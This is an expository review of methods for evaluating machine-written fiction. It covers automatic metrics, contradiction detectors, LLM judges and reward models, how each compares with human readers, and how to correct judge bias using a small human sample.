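Li, Holtzman and colleagues reported that contrastive decoding beat contrastive search on MAUVE, but their annotators compared it only with top-p and one other sampling method. Su and Xu had annotators compare contrastive decoding with contrastive search directly. They used both methods with GPT-2 XL to generate continuations of up to 256 tokens from 32-token prompts. Four native speakers saw pairs of continuations in random order and chose the one more likely to have been written by a human, considering coherence, fluency and informativeness.

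| Texts | MAUVE, decoding v. search | Log-likelihood coherence, decoding v. search | Annotators preferred decoding | Annotators preferred search | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 v. 84.1 | −2.16 v. −1.39 | 29.5% | 68.5% | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 v. 78.0 | −2.19 v. −1.56 | 33.0% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Stories | 93.2 v. 84.7 | −2.09 v. −1.61 | 32.0% | 67.0% | 1.0% |

(MAUVE is multiplied by 100 here.) The metric favoured contrastive decoding in every row, and the annotators favoured contrastive search in every row.

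This is unlikely to be luck. There were 150 prompts, and every percentage is a whole or half number, which suggests 200 judgements per row, or 50 prompts with four annotators each. The four judgements of a pair aren't independent, but even if the annotators had always agreed, leaving only 50 independent observations per row, the *z* values would be 2.8, 2.3 and 2.5, all above 1.96. The annotators were also judging what MAUVE is meant to measure, which is how human a text seems, and this is where it had its correlation of 0.95.

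The reversal may be partly due to how much of each text was scored. Su and Xu followed the earlier paper in computing MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens, while the annotators could read twice as many. Contrastive decoding sometimes got stuck repeating itself, as in one printed example where an account of a Korean War battle turns into the word "company" over and over. If such failures tend to build up late in a passage, the MAUVE scores didn't reflect some of what the annotators disliked.

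Su and Xu list nine human comparisons, six of them taken from Li, Holtzman and colleagues. MAUVE scores match the annotators' preferences in those six, but not in the three that involve contrastive search. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences, but their tables show only that its scores are badly wrong for one method. That is still a serious flaw in a metric used mainly to assess new methods.

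They suggest that a balance between coherence and diversity would follow human preferences better. Their log-likelihood score matches the human preference in all nine comparisons, but it would also have ranked greedy search first, so it can't be used alone. They give no formula for the balance, and they noticed it only after seeing which method had won. The annotators also answered one combined question, so it is unclear whether they chose contrastive search because it made more sense, read more smoothly or was more interesting.

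The name "coherence" doesn't settle much either. By the embedding score in Li, Holtzman and colleagues' paper, contrastive decoding was the more coherent of the two methods. By the log-likelihood score, contrastive search was. (Su and Xu could not reproduce the earlier results for contrastive search and generated its texts again, so the two papers scored different outputs.)

Which of these methods is better hardly matters now, because GPT-2 is obsolete and both need access to a model's token probabilities. But the correlation was high across eight similar settings and didn't hold when a ninth worked differently, which could happen with any metric.

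Two benchmarks tested metrics directly on stories. *OpenMEVA* (2021) found that existing metrics correlated poorly with human judgements and were poor at detecting whether sentences followed from one another. HANNA, from Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), contains 1,056 stories with human ratings on six criteria, including relevance and coherence. The HANNA paper used these ratings to test 72 metrics and also emphasised the metrics' weaknesses. Ratings of single stories make it possible to check whether a metric gives the higher score to the story people prefer, which can't be done with MAUVE. Matching human preferences between stories is harder than matching human rankings of systems, because a metric's errors on individual stories can cancel out when its scores are averaged.

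### Looking for contradictions

None of these scores tests for contradictions, but entailment models do. Given two sentences, an entailment model predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A simple detector runs the model on every pair of sentences in a story and reports an error if the model labels any pair a contradiction.

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested this idea on stories with planted plot holes. A language model picks a fact from the first act of a human-written story, such as that Ruth can't swim, and rewrites the whole story as if the opposite were true. A program then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. People checked roughly 300 of the resulting stories and confirmed a real error in 207. Adding 207 unaltered stories brought the total to 414, with an average length of 731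 words.

The entailment detector correctly judged whether a story had a plot hole 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the same model was 91% accurate on a standard test of sentence pairs. One reason for the gap is that a story contains many pairs. A 40-sentence story has 780, so even if the model wrongly flagged only one pair in 200, it would raise at least one false alarm in about 98% of stories without plot holes. Another reason is that sentences that conflict in isolation can be consistent in context, as when a door is locked in one scene and open in the next because somebody found the key.

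Language models that read the whole story did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 76% of the time, the same as nine English undergraduates who judged a sample of 50 stories. People's mistakes came mostly from overlooking details, while the models counted things as errors that a reader wouldn't, such as a bluff or a talking animal in a fairy tale. On longer stories, averaging 2,703 words, the best model was right only 61% of the time.

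These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform. The task was still hard for some models in late 2025, when *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reported accuracy only slightly above 50% before training.

### Counting errors in long stories

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that finds consistency errors in stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to search a story for 19 types of error, from wrong dates to changing eye colour, and the model must quote both conflicting passages. To test the detector, the researchers had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The detector found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists found far fewer, 171 according to the paper's text but an average of 138.5 according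 to its table.

The paper takes this as evidence that the detector is more reliable than human experts, but the comparison shows that people miss most errors when they read in a great hurry. The novelists each read all 200 stories within two days, for a dollar a story. The model that wrote these stories averaged 5,424 words on the main benchmark. At that length, reading all 200 once at 240 words a minute would take 75 hours.

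Planted errors may also be easier for a program to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested systems that review scientific papers, and all of them did worse on real mistakes than on contradictions that a language model had inserted. People who checked 50 of the inserted contradictions judged that 34% didn't fit with the neighbouring sentences, which could make those contradictions easier to detect.

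*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared memory systems for models that write long fiction, and included a small study of unplanted errors. Two readers checked each of 36 stories for the same 19 types of error, making 684 yes-or-no decisions. Both readers saw an error in 7 cases, and only one did in another 11. After a coordinator settled the disagreements, 5 errors remained. A judge model found 4 of these and raised 4 false alarms.

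The total of 5 is odd, because the two readers had already agreed on 7. If the coordinator ruled only on disagreements, the total can't be lower than 7. Some of the judge's false alarms may therefore have been real errors.

If the results are taken at face value, half of the judge's reports were wrong, compared with 12% for the detector in *Lost in Stories*. Yet the judge raised fewer false alarms per story, 0.11 compared with 0.36. A larger share of its reports were false because the judge's stories had only about one error for every seven stories, while the detector's had five planted errors each. As models make fewer mistakes, a growing share of what a detector reports will be false unless the detector improves too.

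The judge and the readers both found the most errors in stories by the same system. But the readers' totals for the three systems were one, three and one, so this agreement depends on a difference of only two errors.

To allow for length, researchers usually divide the number of errors by the number of words:

error density = errors / (words / 10,000)

Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, found that measuring the density of contradictions with a judge model stops working for very long stories. A judge model reading 50,000 or 100,000 words doesn't list every contradiction, so its count grows more slowly than the text. For an early version of their writing system, the measured density fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again between 50,000 and 100,000, though the writing hadn't improved. To correct for this,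 they give the judge the whole story but count only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

Densities from different papers aren't comparable, even at the same length. Li, Guo and colleagues report 0.113 for GPT-5, while Wan and Chen report 5.4 for the newer GPT-5.6 Luna writing about 10,000 words in one go. The newer model is unlikely to be 48 times worse. Wan and Chen used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that can't fully explain the gap, because *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* used the same judge and reports densities between 0.185 and 1.35 for stories by GPT-5. The judge's instructions and the way the systems produce the stories must also matter.

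Li, Guo and colleagues also rank systems on each prompt by words / (1 + errors). This treats a 10,000-word story with one error as equal to a 5,000-word story with none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro because its stories were much longer, even though its error density was higher (0.520 against 0.305). The ranking does not measure whether readers would accept more errors in exchange for longer stories.

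### Do readers prefer the story with fewer errors?

Dr Watson's war wound is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories, an example that Ahuja and colleagues take from the philosopher David Lewis. A contradiction detector should report this inconsistency, even though it hasn't put many readers off the stories. Li, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate twist.

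There is some evidence that readers prefer more logical stories. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), one reader compared very short stories from two versions of a Llama model without knowing which was which. The reader preferred the version with the higher automatic score for being logical, rational and complete (2.48 against 2.22) for 36 of 50 prompts (72%), which is unlikely to be due to chance. But this is one person's taste, and the two versions may have differed in other ways that the reader liked. The result also doesn't show whether the reader preferred the higher-scoring story in each pair.

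Researchers have found a much weaker link between scores and ratings of individual stories. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) reports correlations of only 0.16 and 0.11 between its measured coherence scores and readers' ratings of coherence, so each score explains less than 3% of the variation in the ratings. The same readers rated real stories well above generated ones for coherence and enjoyment, but not clearly higher for surprise, possibly because a story that makes no sense is also surprising.

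*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* suggests how a system can score highest for consistency and still rank last overall. Readers scored 15 complete 14-chapter stories written by three systems. The system that gave the writing model the full text so far scored highest for world and coherence (88 out of 100) and for following the prompt (96), but lowest for style and creativity (72). It came last overall, with 80.1 against 80.5 and 84.5. The overall score gave style and creativity three times the weight of world and coherence. With equal weights, it would have come second.

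## Can a language model take the annotator's place?

Judge models usually agree with readers more often than chance, but published agreement figures for creative text range from 40% to about 80%. Much of this variation comes from differences in study design, such as how many people judged each text and how researchers treated ties. The models also have biases, and the reasons they give for their verdicts don't always reveal these biases.

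### Prompting a judge model

To compare the continuations of Ruth's story, a researcher writes a prompt that contains the opening, both continuations, the criterion and the required answer format. The model answers "A" or "B". The researcher then runs the prompt again with the continuations swapped. A continuation wins only if the model picks it both times. Otherwise, the researcher records a tie or, like Ueda and Takayanagi, discards the item.

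Running the judge a second time with the order reversed is worthwhile because its verdict can change. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, swapped the two stories in each of 30 pairs. The judge kept its verdict on 77% of pairs when asked which story followed its instructions better, and on 83% when asked which was better written. Its verdicts were no steadier when it had to assess each component of the stories before choosing (70% and 80%).

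A judge's reported accuracy depends on how the researcher counts unstable verdicts, just as a win rate depends on how the researcher counts ties. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs in both orders, pick the readers' favourite both times on 60, pick the other text both times on 20, and change its pick when the order changes on the last 20. Its accuracy is 75% if the researcher drops the unstable pairs, but 60% if they count as failures.

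### Training a reward model

A reward model scores each text separately, so it has no order to be biased by. To build one, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs in which people preferred one text. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Here *r*₁ is the score of the preferred text and *r*₂ the score of the other. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the scores as strengths. If the preferred text scores 2 and the other scores 1, the model gives the actual preference a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the model more.

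A researcher can give a prompted judge a new criterion by writing one sentence, but a reward model applies only the preferences in its training data. If the readers who supplied those preferences liked jokes, the model will reward jokes, even if the researcher wants to measure consistency.

### LitBench

On Reddit's r/WritingPrompts forum, members post story ideas, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) turned these votes into 2,480 test pairs and used them to compare prompted judges with reward models.

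The researchers first filtered the votes, because a story can collect votes for reasons unrelated to its writing. They kept only stories with at least 10 votes and excluded pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. In every pair, the winner appeared later than the loser, so extra time on the site can't explain its lead. The longer story had won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

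Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best prompted judge and matched the votes on 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 and three other large models scored 70% or 71%, and two small open models scored below 60%. A reward model based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which the researchers trained on 43,827 older pairs, reached 78%, as did a model they trained to answer "A" or "B". The margin of error with this many pairs is about two points, so the trained models' lead is very unlikely to be luck.

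Fein and colleagues gave the model judges some help in matching the forum's tastes. They wrote six prompts and used a separate set of 500 pairs to choose the best one for each model family. Three of the six prompts asked which story would get more votes on Reddit, which is a different question from which story is better.

Training a model to write out its reasons before answering lowered its accuracy to 72%. But the reasons it learned to imitate came from GPT-4.1, which matched the votes on only 70% of pairs, so this result is weak evidence that reasoning in general makes such judgements worse.

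### Do the votes measure novelty or consistency?

A vote shows that a reader liked a story but not why. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to find out what the winners had in common. Many winners had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. Only a few losers were incoherent or ungrammatical. The votes therefore seem to tell us something about novelty but rather little about consistency. The letters to the lake might do well on this forum and lose very few votes because of the ferry.

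A statistical analysis is consistent with this. The researchers trained a small model to find recurring differences between winners and losers, and used a language model to describe each difference in words. Winners more often had a protagonist's inner thoughts, stories about storytelling, and witty dialogue. Losers more often had sustained first-person narration and long explanations of an invented world. None of the ten differences they list is about contradictions. These differences predicted the winner of 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 78% for the best reward models, so most of what the reward models learned is still unexplained.

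To test the Llama reward model on new stories, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They chose the story it had ranked higher 56.4% of the time. The preprint of *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) gave this result as 57% against 41%, and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task.

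This is a modest result for a choice between the best and worst of 64 stories. Some of the shortfall may come from disagreement among the readers, which no model could overcome. The share of pairs in which the reward model picked the majority's favourite would show how much of the shortfall is due to the model.

The trained model also did badly on five other benchmarks, which consist largely of machine-written text and edited drafts. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth. It had learned what one forum's readers like in human stories, and this helped little with other texts and readers.

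### StoryRMB

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, a benchmark in which most of the stories come from language models. Each of its 1,133 items has a prompt and four stories, and the model being tested must pick the one labelled best. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Among existing models, GPT-4o did best with 66%, followed by Grok 3 with 62% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 57%. The paper's own reward model, StoryReward-Qwen, scored 75%.

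These scores aren't comparable with LitBench's, because picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. A judge with an independent 87% chance of ranking the best story above each of the other three would get 0.87³, or 66%, of the items right.

The benchmark sorts its items by the criterion that most separates the best story from the rest:

| Criterion | GPT-4o | StoryReward-Qwen |
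|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 63% | 78% |
| Creativity | 64% | 79% |
| Characterisation | 66% | 72% |
| Fluency | 73% | 74% |
| Relevance | 68% | 69% |

The trained model's advantage is almost entirely in coherence, creativity and characterisation. GPT-4o was already about as good at recognising fluent and relevant stories.

But the labels are only partly human. Four language models ranked the stories, and people then checked the result. People ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. Someone checking a proposed answer may accept a choice they wouldn't have made, so a high score could partly reflect agreement with other language models. The same four models' scores also determined which criterion each item belongs to. A language model chose the labels for more than half of StoryReward's 100,000 training pairs.

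The judges in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

### When the judge gives nearly everything full marks

The 2026 study *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, led from the University of Bologna, compared a judge model's ratings with those of readers on 11 dimensions of creativity. It used 100 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 100 stories by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The readers were 115 people who gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, rated the same stories one dimension at a time. Authorship was hidden from both the readers and the model. The table gives average marks out of five, with human stories first.

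| Dimension | Marks from people | Marks from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 v. 3.50 | 4.42 v. 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 v. 3.48 | 4.61 v. 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 v. 3.54 | 4.86 v. 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 v. 3.63 | 4.43 v. 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 v. 3.23 | 4.34 v. 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 v. 3.18 | 4.20 v. 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 v. 3.18 | 4.68 v. 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 v. 3.07 | 4.77 v. 4.90 |
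| Usefulness | 3.03 v. 3.12 | 3.53 v. 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 v. 3.08 | 4.65 v. 5.00 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 v. 3.27 | 4.90 v. 5.00 |

The judge scored machine stories significantly higher on all 11 dimensions. People's scores differed significantly only for authenticity and elaboration, also in the machines' favour, and neither difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 tests. People's averages still favoured machine stories on ten dimensions, usually by less than the judge's did, and leaned the other way only on surprise.

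The researchers may have underestimated the differences that readers would normally see. About 91% of participants were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who chose Italian read them in a machine's wording.

The judge gave all 100 machine stories full marks on six dimensions, including originality and overall creativity. This is a more serious problem for comparing systems, because the scores can't be used to tell which of the five models wrote more original stories. A pairwise prompt would at least have forced the judge to choose between stories.

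The researchers compared the judge's ranking of the human stories, where its marks varied more, with the readers' ranking. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. With so few ratings per story, the readers' averages are noisy, and no judge could have matched them closely. But the rankings for elaboration were related despite equally few ratings, so noise is probably not the whole explanation for surprise.

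(Usefulness is a special case. The study defined it partly as how well a story answers its prompt, but the judge's instructions appear to have included only the story.)

The judge also seems to have judged creativity differently from people. People's marks for overall creativity correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. The judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration and not at all with surprise. Llama 3.3 tended to give lower marks for novelty and originality to stories that it found harder to predict word by word. Its preference for machine stories could explain this if those stories were also more predictable.

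The same study tested seven formulas against the readers' marks, and most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2:

| Formula | What it measures | Correlation with readers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | Wording not found in a large web corpus | 0.07 with creativity, at most 0.11 with anything else |
| Perplexity | How unpredictable a language model finds the words | −0.23 with effectiveness, −0.21 with elaboration |
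| Sentence diversity | How far apart the sentences' embeddings are | Generally negative |
| Adjusted distinct-*n* | Variety of words, allowing for length | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value |
| Compression of word types | Repetition in the sequence of nouns, verbs and so on | 0.29 with elaboration |
| Template rate | Share of the text that uses common grammatical patterns | Weakly negative with originality and novelty for human stories |
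| Templates per token | How densely those patterns overlap | Weakly negative with surprise, originality and value |

The strongest positive result came from a measure of repetitive grammar, but it predicted how detailed a story seemed rather than how novel. The Creativity Index did much worse in this study than on Saakyan and colleagues' pairs of human and machine-written imitations. Readers in this study saw little difference between human and machine stories, so a metric couldn't score well merely by telling them apart.

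### Why agreement ranges from 40% to 80%

In three studies from 2026, people and judge models assessed more specific qualities. Singh and colleagues gave six open models 160 writing tasks, either with all the requirements at once or with one new requirement per turn. One task was to write a story about an android, using the phrase "cold silicon dawn". For 30 pairs of stories, with each pair written by one model under the two conditions, one person per pair judged which story followed the requirements better and which was better written.

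In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) had five people rank the novelty of 30 solutions to practical problems. The problems required unconventional uses of everyday objects. A judge model compared the solutions two at a time to produce its own ranking.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that writes research proposals. Two experienced researchers compared proposals by three systems with reference proposals on the same topics, and GPT-5.1 judged which proposal in each pair was more original.

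| Study | Question | Human standard | Agreement with the judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Which follows the requirements better? | One person per pair, 30 pairs | 63% | 46% to 78% |
| Singh and colleagues | Which is better written? | One person per pair, 30 pairs | 40% | 25% to 58% |
| Kargupta and colleagues | Which is more original? | Two experts, 60 judgements | 72% | 59% to 82% |
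| Tan and colleagues | Which is more novel? | Average of five rankings, 30 solutions | 82% of pairs in the same order (rank correlation 0.80) | Not calculated |

The studies are too different to show that judge models are good at judging novelty, fair at judging whether a text follows instructions and bad at judging literary quality. Even within Singh and colleagues' study, the gap between 63% and 40% is only seven pairs. The gap may well be real, because checking for a required phrase is simpler than weighing the many things that affect quality, but 30 pairs are too few to establish it.

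Ties explain part of the spread. Singh and colleagues let participants call a tie, so if all three answers were equally common, guessing would agree with them about 33% of the time. Kargupta and colleagues dropped the ties, which raises the agreement expected from guessing to 50%. Their counts are consistent with each expert judging 33 pairs and six of the 66 judgements being dropped as ties. If those six had counted as disagreements, agreement would have been 65%. (The paper gives 72.4%, but its count of 43 out of 60 is 71.7%.) The 40% is still low after allowing for ties, because a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was only 0.08 for writing quality, compared with 0.54 for the requirements.

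The number of people behind each human verdict matters more than it might seem. Tan and colleagues' five rankings had an average correlation of only 0.49 with one another. Averaging them cancels much of the individual variation, so the judge matches the average better than it matches any one person. Its expected correlation with a single person is roughly

0.80 × √((1 + 4 × 0.49) / 5) ≈ 0.62

which corresponds to the same order on about 72% of pairs, if the underlying opinions follow a normal distribution. The ten-point drop from 82% comes entirely from changing the human standard. Singh and colleagues' judge faced the harder version of the test, with one person's opinion on each pair.

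Agreement is also easier when the texts differ greatly. Tan and colleagues' solutions came from three models of very different ability. In Kargupta and colleagues' main evaluation, GPT-5.1 chose the reference over GPT-4.1's proposal about 88% of the time, so many of the pairs that people judged may have had an obvious winner. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, compared stories by the same model on the same task.

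When people barely prefer one system to another, small errors by a language-model judge can easily change the ranking. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) collected 11,012 comparisons of marketing ideas from 678 advertising and marketing professionals. The best of the 16 models would beat the worst only 61% of the time. The rankings from three language-model judge setups had weak and inconsistent correlations with the professionals' ranking.

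Singh and colleagues' second human study is better evidence about individual criteria, because the same three people rated all 100 stories. The automatic marks came mostly from two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Their correlation with the people's average marks was 0.63 for structure and coherence, 0.62 for craft, 0.51 for characterisation, 0.50 for suitability to the genre and 0.44 for originality. The three people also agreed least on originality, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for structure. The lower correlation on originality may therefore be due as much to disagreement among the people as to the models.

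Checking whether a judge agrees with itself is no substitute for comparing it with people. In the 30-pair study, the judge was more consistent on writing quality than on requirements when the order of the texts changed, but it agreed with people less often on writing quality.

### Labels in the prompt

A judge can also respond to information unrelated to the writing. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave 100 pairs of stories from LitBench to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They added a sentence saying that a person had written the first story and a language model the second, then swapped the labels. LitBench consists of human stories, so the machine label was always false.

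GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled "human" and 62% when it was labelled "language model". For Gemini the figures were 83% and 61%. GPT-4o also chose the first story 77% of the time when it was labelled as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, but 61% when the dates were reversed. Reversing the dates changed Gemini's rate by only four points.

Both models had to give a reason for each choice. They cited qualities such as clarity and fluency and never mentioned a label. Swapping the labels revealed a problem that reading these explanations would have missed. The researchers didn't test a remedy, but the obvious one is to remove names, dates and other clues about the source from the prompt.

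The study swapped the labels but kept the stories in the same order. GPT-4o chose the first story about 70% of the time on average, which could mean that it had an order bias or that the first stories were better. Running each pair in both orders would have distinguished the two.

### Length and machine prose

To measure how a reward model acquires a preference for length, Fein and colleagues trained a small one on about a million Reddit pairs without balancing the lengths. The model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, and its accuracy on the balanced test pairs levelled off at 70%. Training on the much smaller balanced set gave better results. A prompted judge has no training pairs to balance, but a researcher can at least check how often it picks the longer text and compare this with people's choices.

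Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, is harder to remove. The standard precaution is to use a judge that wrote none of the texts. The Bologna researchers call their judge's bias self-preference, but the judge, Llama 3.3, wrote none of the stories. It favoured machine prose in general, so using an outside judge did not prevent the bias.

In Kargupta and colleagues' originality test, the judge had a more direct conflict of interest. GPT-5.1 wrote the reference proposals, reconstructing them from public records of funded projects, and then judged whether other systems' proposals were more original. Any preference for its own writing would have lowered every system's score. The researchers also compared systems directly, without the references, and their 8-billion-parameter system beat GPT-4.1 on originality in 87% of pairs. That comparison avoids the conflict, though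 GPT-5.1 might still favour writing by an older model from the same company.

Xia and colleagues found that existing reward models tended to favour machine stories over human ones, and tried to correct this by training on pairs in which the better story was human. Contrasting human and machine stories directly worked poorly, because the two differed so much on the surface that the reward model learned to separate them too quickly. For some of the pairs, they therefore had two language models continue the same human story. Only one was given the human author's continuation, and its version became the preferred text. Both texts in such a pair are machine-written, so the reward model can't succeed by recognising human prose. The researchers checked only 20 pairs to verify that the guided continuation was better.

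## When can automatic scores replace human comparisons at scale?

An automatic score can replace annotators in a comparison of systems if its mistakes don't favour one of the systems. Accuracy on individual pairs isn't enough to show this, because two equally accurate judge models can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. A small sample of human judgements can correct for a judge model's bias, but this usually saves less human work than one might hope.

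### Two judges with the same accuracy

Suppose people prefer system A's continuation to system B's in 60% of pairs. A judge model matches them on 73% of pairs, as the best prompted judge did in *LitBench*. If it is equally accurate whichever system won, the share of pairs it awards to A is

0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 = 54.6%

The first term is the share of A's wins that the judge gets right, and the second is the share of B's wins that it wrongly gives to A. The judge still ranks A above B, but A's lead over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 4.6. Smaller leads take more pairs to detect, so the judge needs (10/4.6)², or nearly five, times as many pairs as people would, which hardly matters when each verdict costs little.

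Now suppose the judge has a weakness for B's style. It recognises 85% of B's wins but only 65% of A's. Its accuracy is still 73% (0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.85), but the share it awards to A is

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 45%

B is now ahead. This false result would easily pass a significance test with 1,000 pairs and would look certain with 100,000, because adding verdicts narrows the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the true value.

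Conversely, a judge that always chose A would match people on only 60% of pairs but would still pick the right system.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give a formula for the distortion. If people prefer a system in a share *b* of pairs, and the judge recognises a share *p* of its wins and a share *q* of its losses, then

bias = (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

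For the second judge, this is 0.15 × 0.40 − 0.35 × 0.60, or −15 points, the gap between 60% and 45%. If the bias were the same for every system, the ranking wouldn't change, but accuracy alone doesn't guarantee equal bias. A judge that agrees with people at a rate *r* can have a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction. In the worst case, it can therefore be trusted to rank two systems only when they differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), which is 54 points for a judge that is 73% accurate.

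Dorner and colleagues show one way this bias can arise. They used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama's answers were 79% correct, but scoring with them badly scrambled the order of the ten best models. When a better model correctly answers a question that Llama got wrong, the key marks the answer as a mistake. In the same way, a judge that fails to recognise a good joke will penalise the system that writes better jokes.

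### Five judges on the same votes

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a preregistered study, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each in both orders. The comparisons covered nine systems, and each came with one human vote. The votes gave a statistically significant winner for 23 pairs of systems. The table shows how each judge did.

| Judge | Kappa with the votes | Rank correlation with the human ranking (τ) | Significant winners named, of 23 | Correct winners |
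|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

All the kappas are low, partly because each comparison had only one vote and partly because the researchers had removed the human ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement. Two of the judges still ranked the systems almost exactly as people did, with 2 of the 36 possible pairs in a different order, but Luna's ranking was only loosely related to the human one. Han and Kim had predicted a median rank correlation above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

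Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, the weaker judges didn't always reproduce the human winner reliably. Luna failed on 16 of the 23 pairs, Opus on 8 and Sonnet on 6. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the voters did, an uneven error like the one in the second example above. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to reproduce the human winner reliably on 22 of the pairs, while the human votes needed 50 or more on eight. When a judge's verdicts generally agree with the human votes, they can be more consistent than those votes, probably because the judge applies the same standard throughout, while each vote may come from a different person.

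(The larger Anthropic models did worse than the small one. This shows that Haiku's preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, which isn't the same as being a better critic.)

Checking one judge against another company's model helped little. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite gained nothing, because both made the same single mistake. When either was paired with Luna, the two judges agreed on a significant winner for only 8 of the 23 pairs, and 7 of those were correct. A majority vote of all five judges ranked the systems less accurately than the best single judge. Without human votes, a researcher couldn't tell whether two agreeing judges were both right or both wrong.

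The comparisons covered all kinds of requests to chatbots, so the figures may be different for stories. But scores calculated by formula also match human judgements better for whole systems than for individual items. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, ranked question-answering systems much as people did. On the individual answers of one system, however, its correlation with human judgements was only 0.31. It gave low scores to most wrong answers, but also to many correct answers worded differently from the reference. Either a system's score or the quality of its answers could therefore improve without the other.

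### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A researcher who has some human comparisons can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Count a verdict as 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Then

corrected share for A = judge's average on all pairs + average of (human − judge) on the pairs that both assessed

Suppose the second judge prefers A in 45% of 100,000 pairs. Annotators read a random 1,000 of those pairs and prefer A in 600, while the judge chose A in 450 of the same 1,000. Adding this 15-point difference to the judge's 45% gives a corrected share of 60%. A real sample would include some random error, but the corrected estimate wouldn't systematically favour either system, however biased the judge is. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. It requires a random sample, so annotators can't choose the pairs that look easiest.

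In this example, the judge's 100,000 verdicts did not make the estimate more precise. The annotators alone would have given A 60% with a standard error of 1.55 points, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 1.57. Subtracting the judge's verdicts on the shared pairs removes the judge's bias, but it also adds the noise in those verdicts to the estimate.

The remedy is to give the correction a weight, *w*:

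estimate = human average + *w* × (judge's average on all pairs − judge's average on the shared pairs)

With *w* = 1 this is the plain correction, and with *w* = 0 it ignores the judge. If the automatic sample is very large, almost all the uncertainty comes from the *n* shared pairs, and the variance of the estimate is

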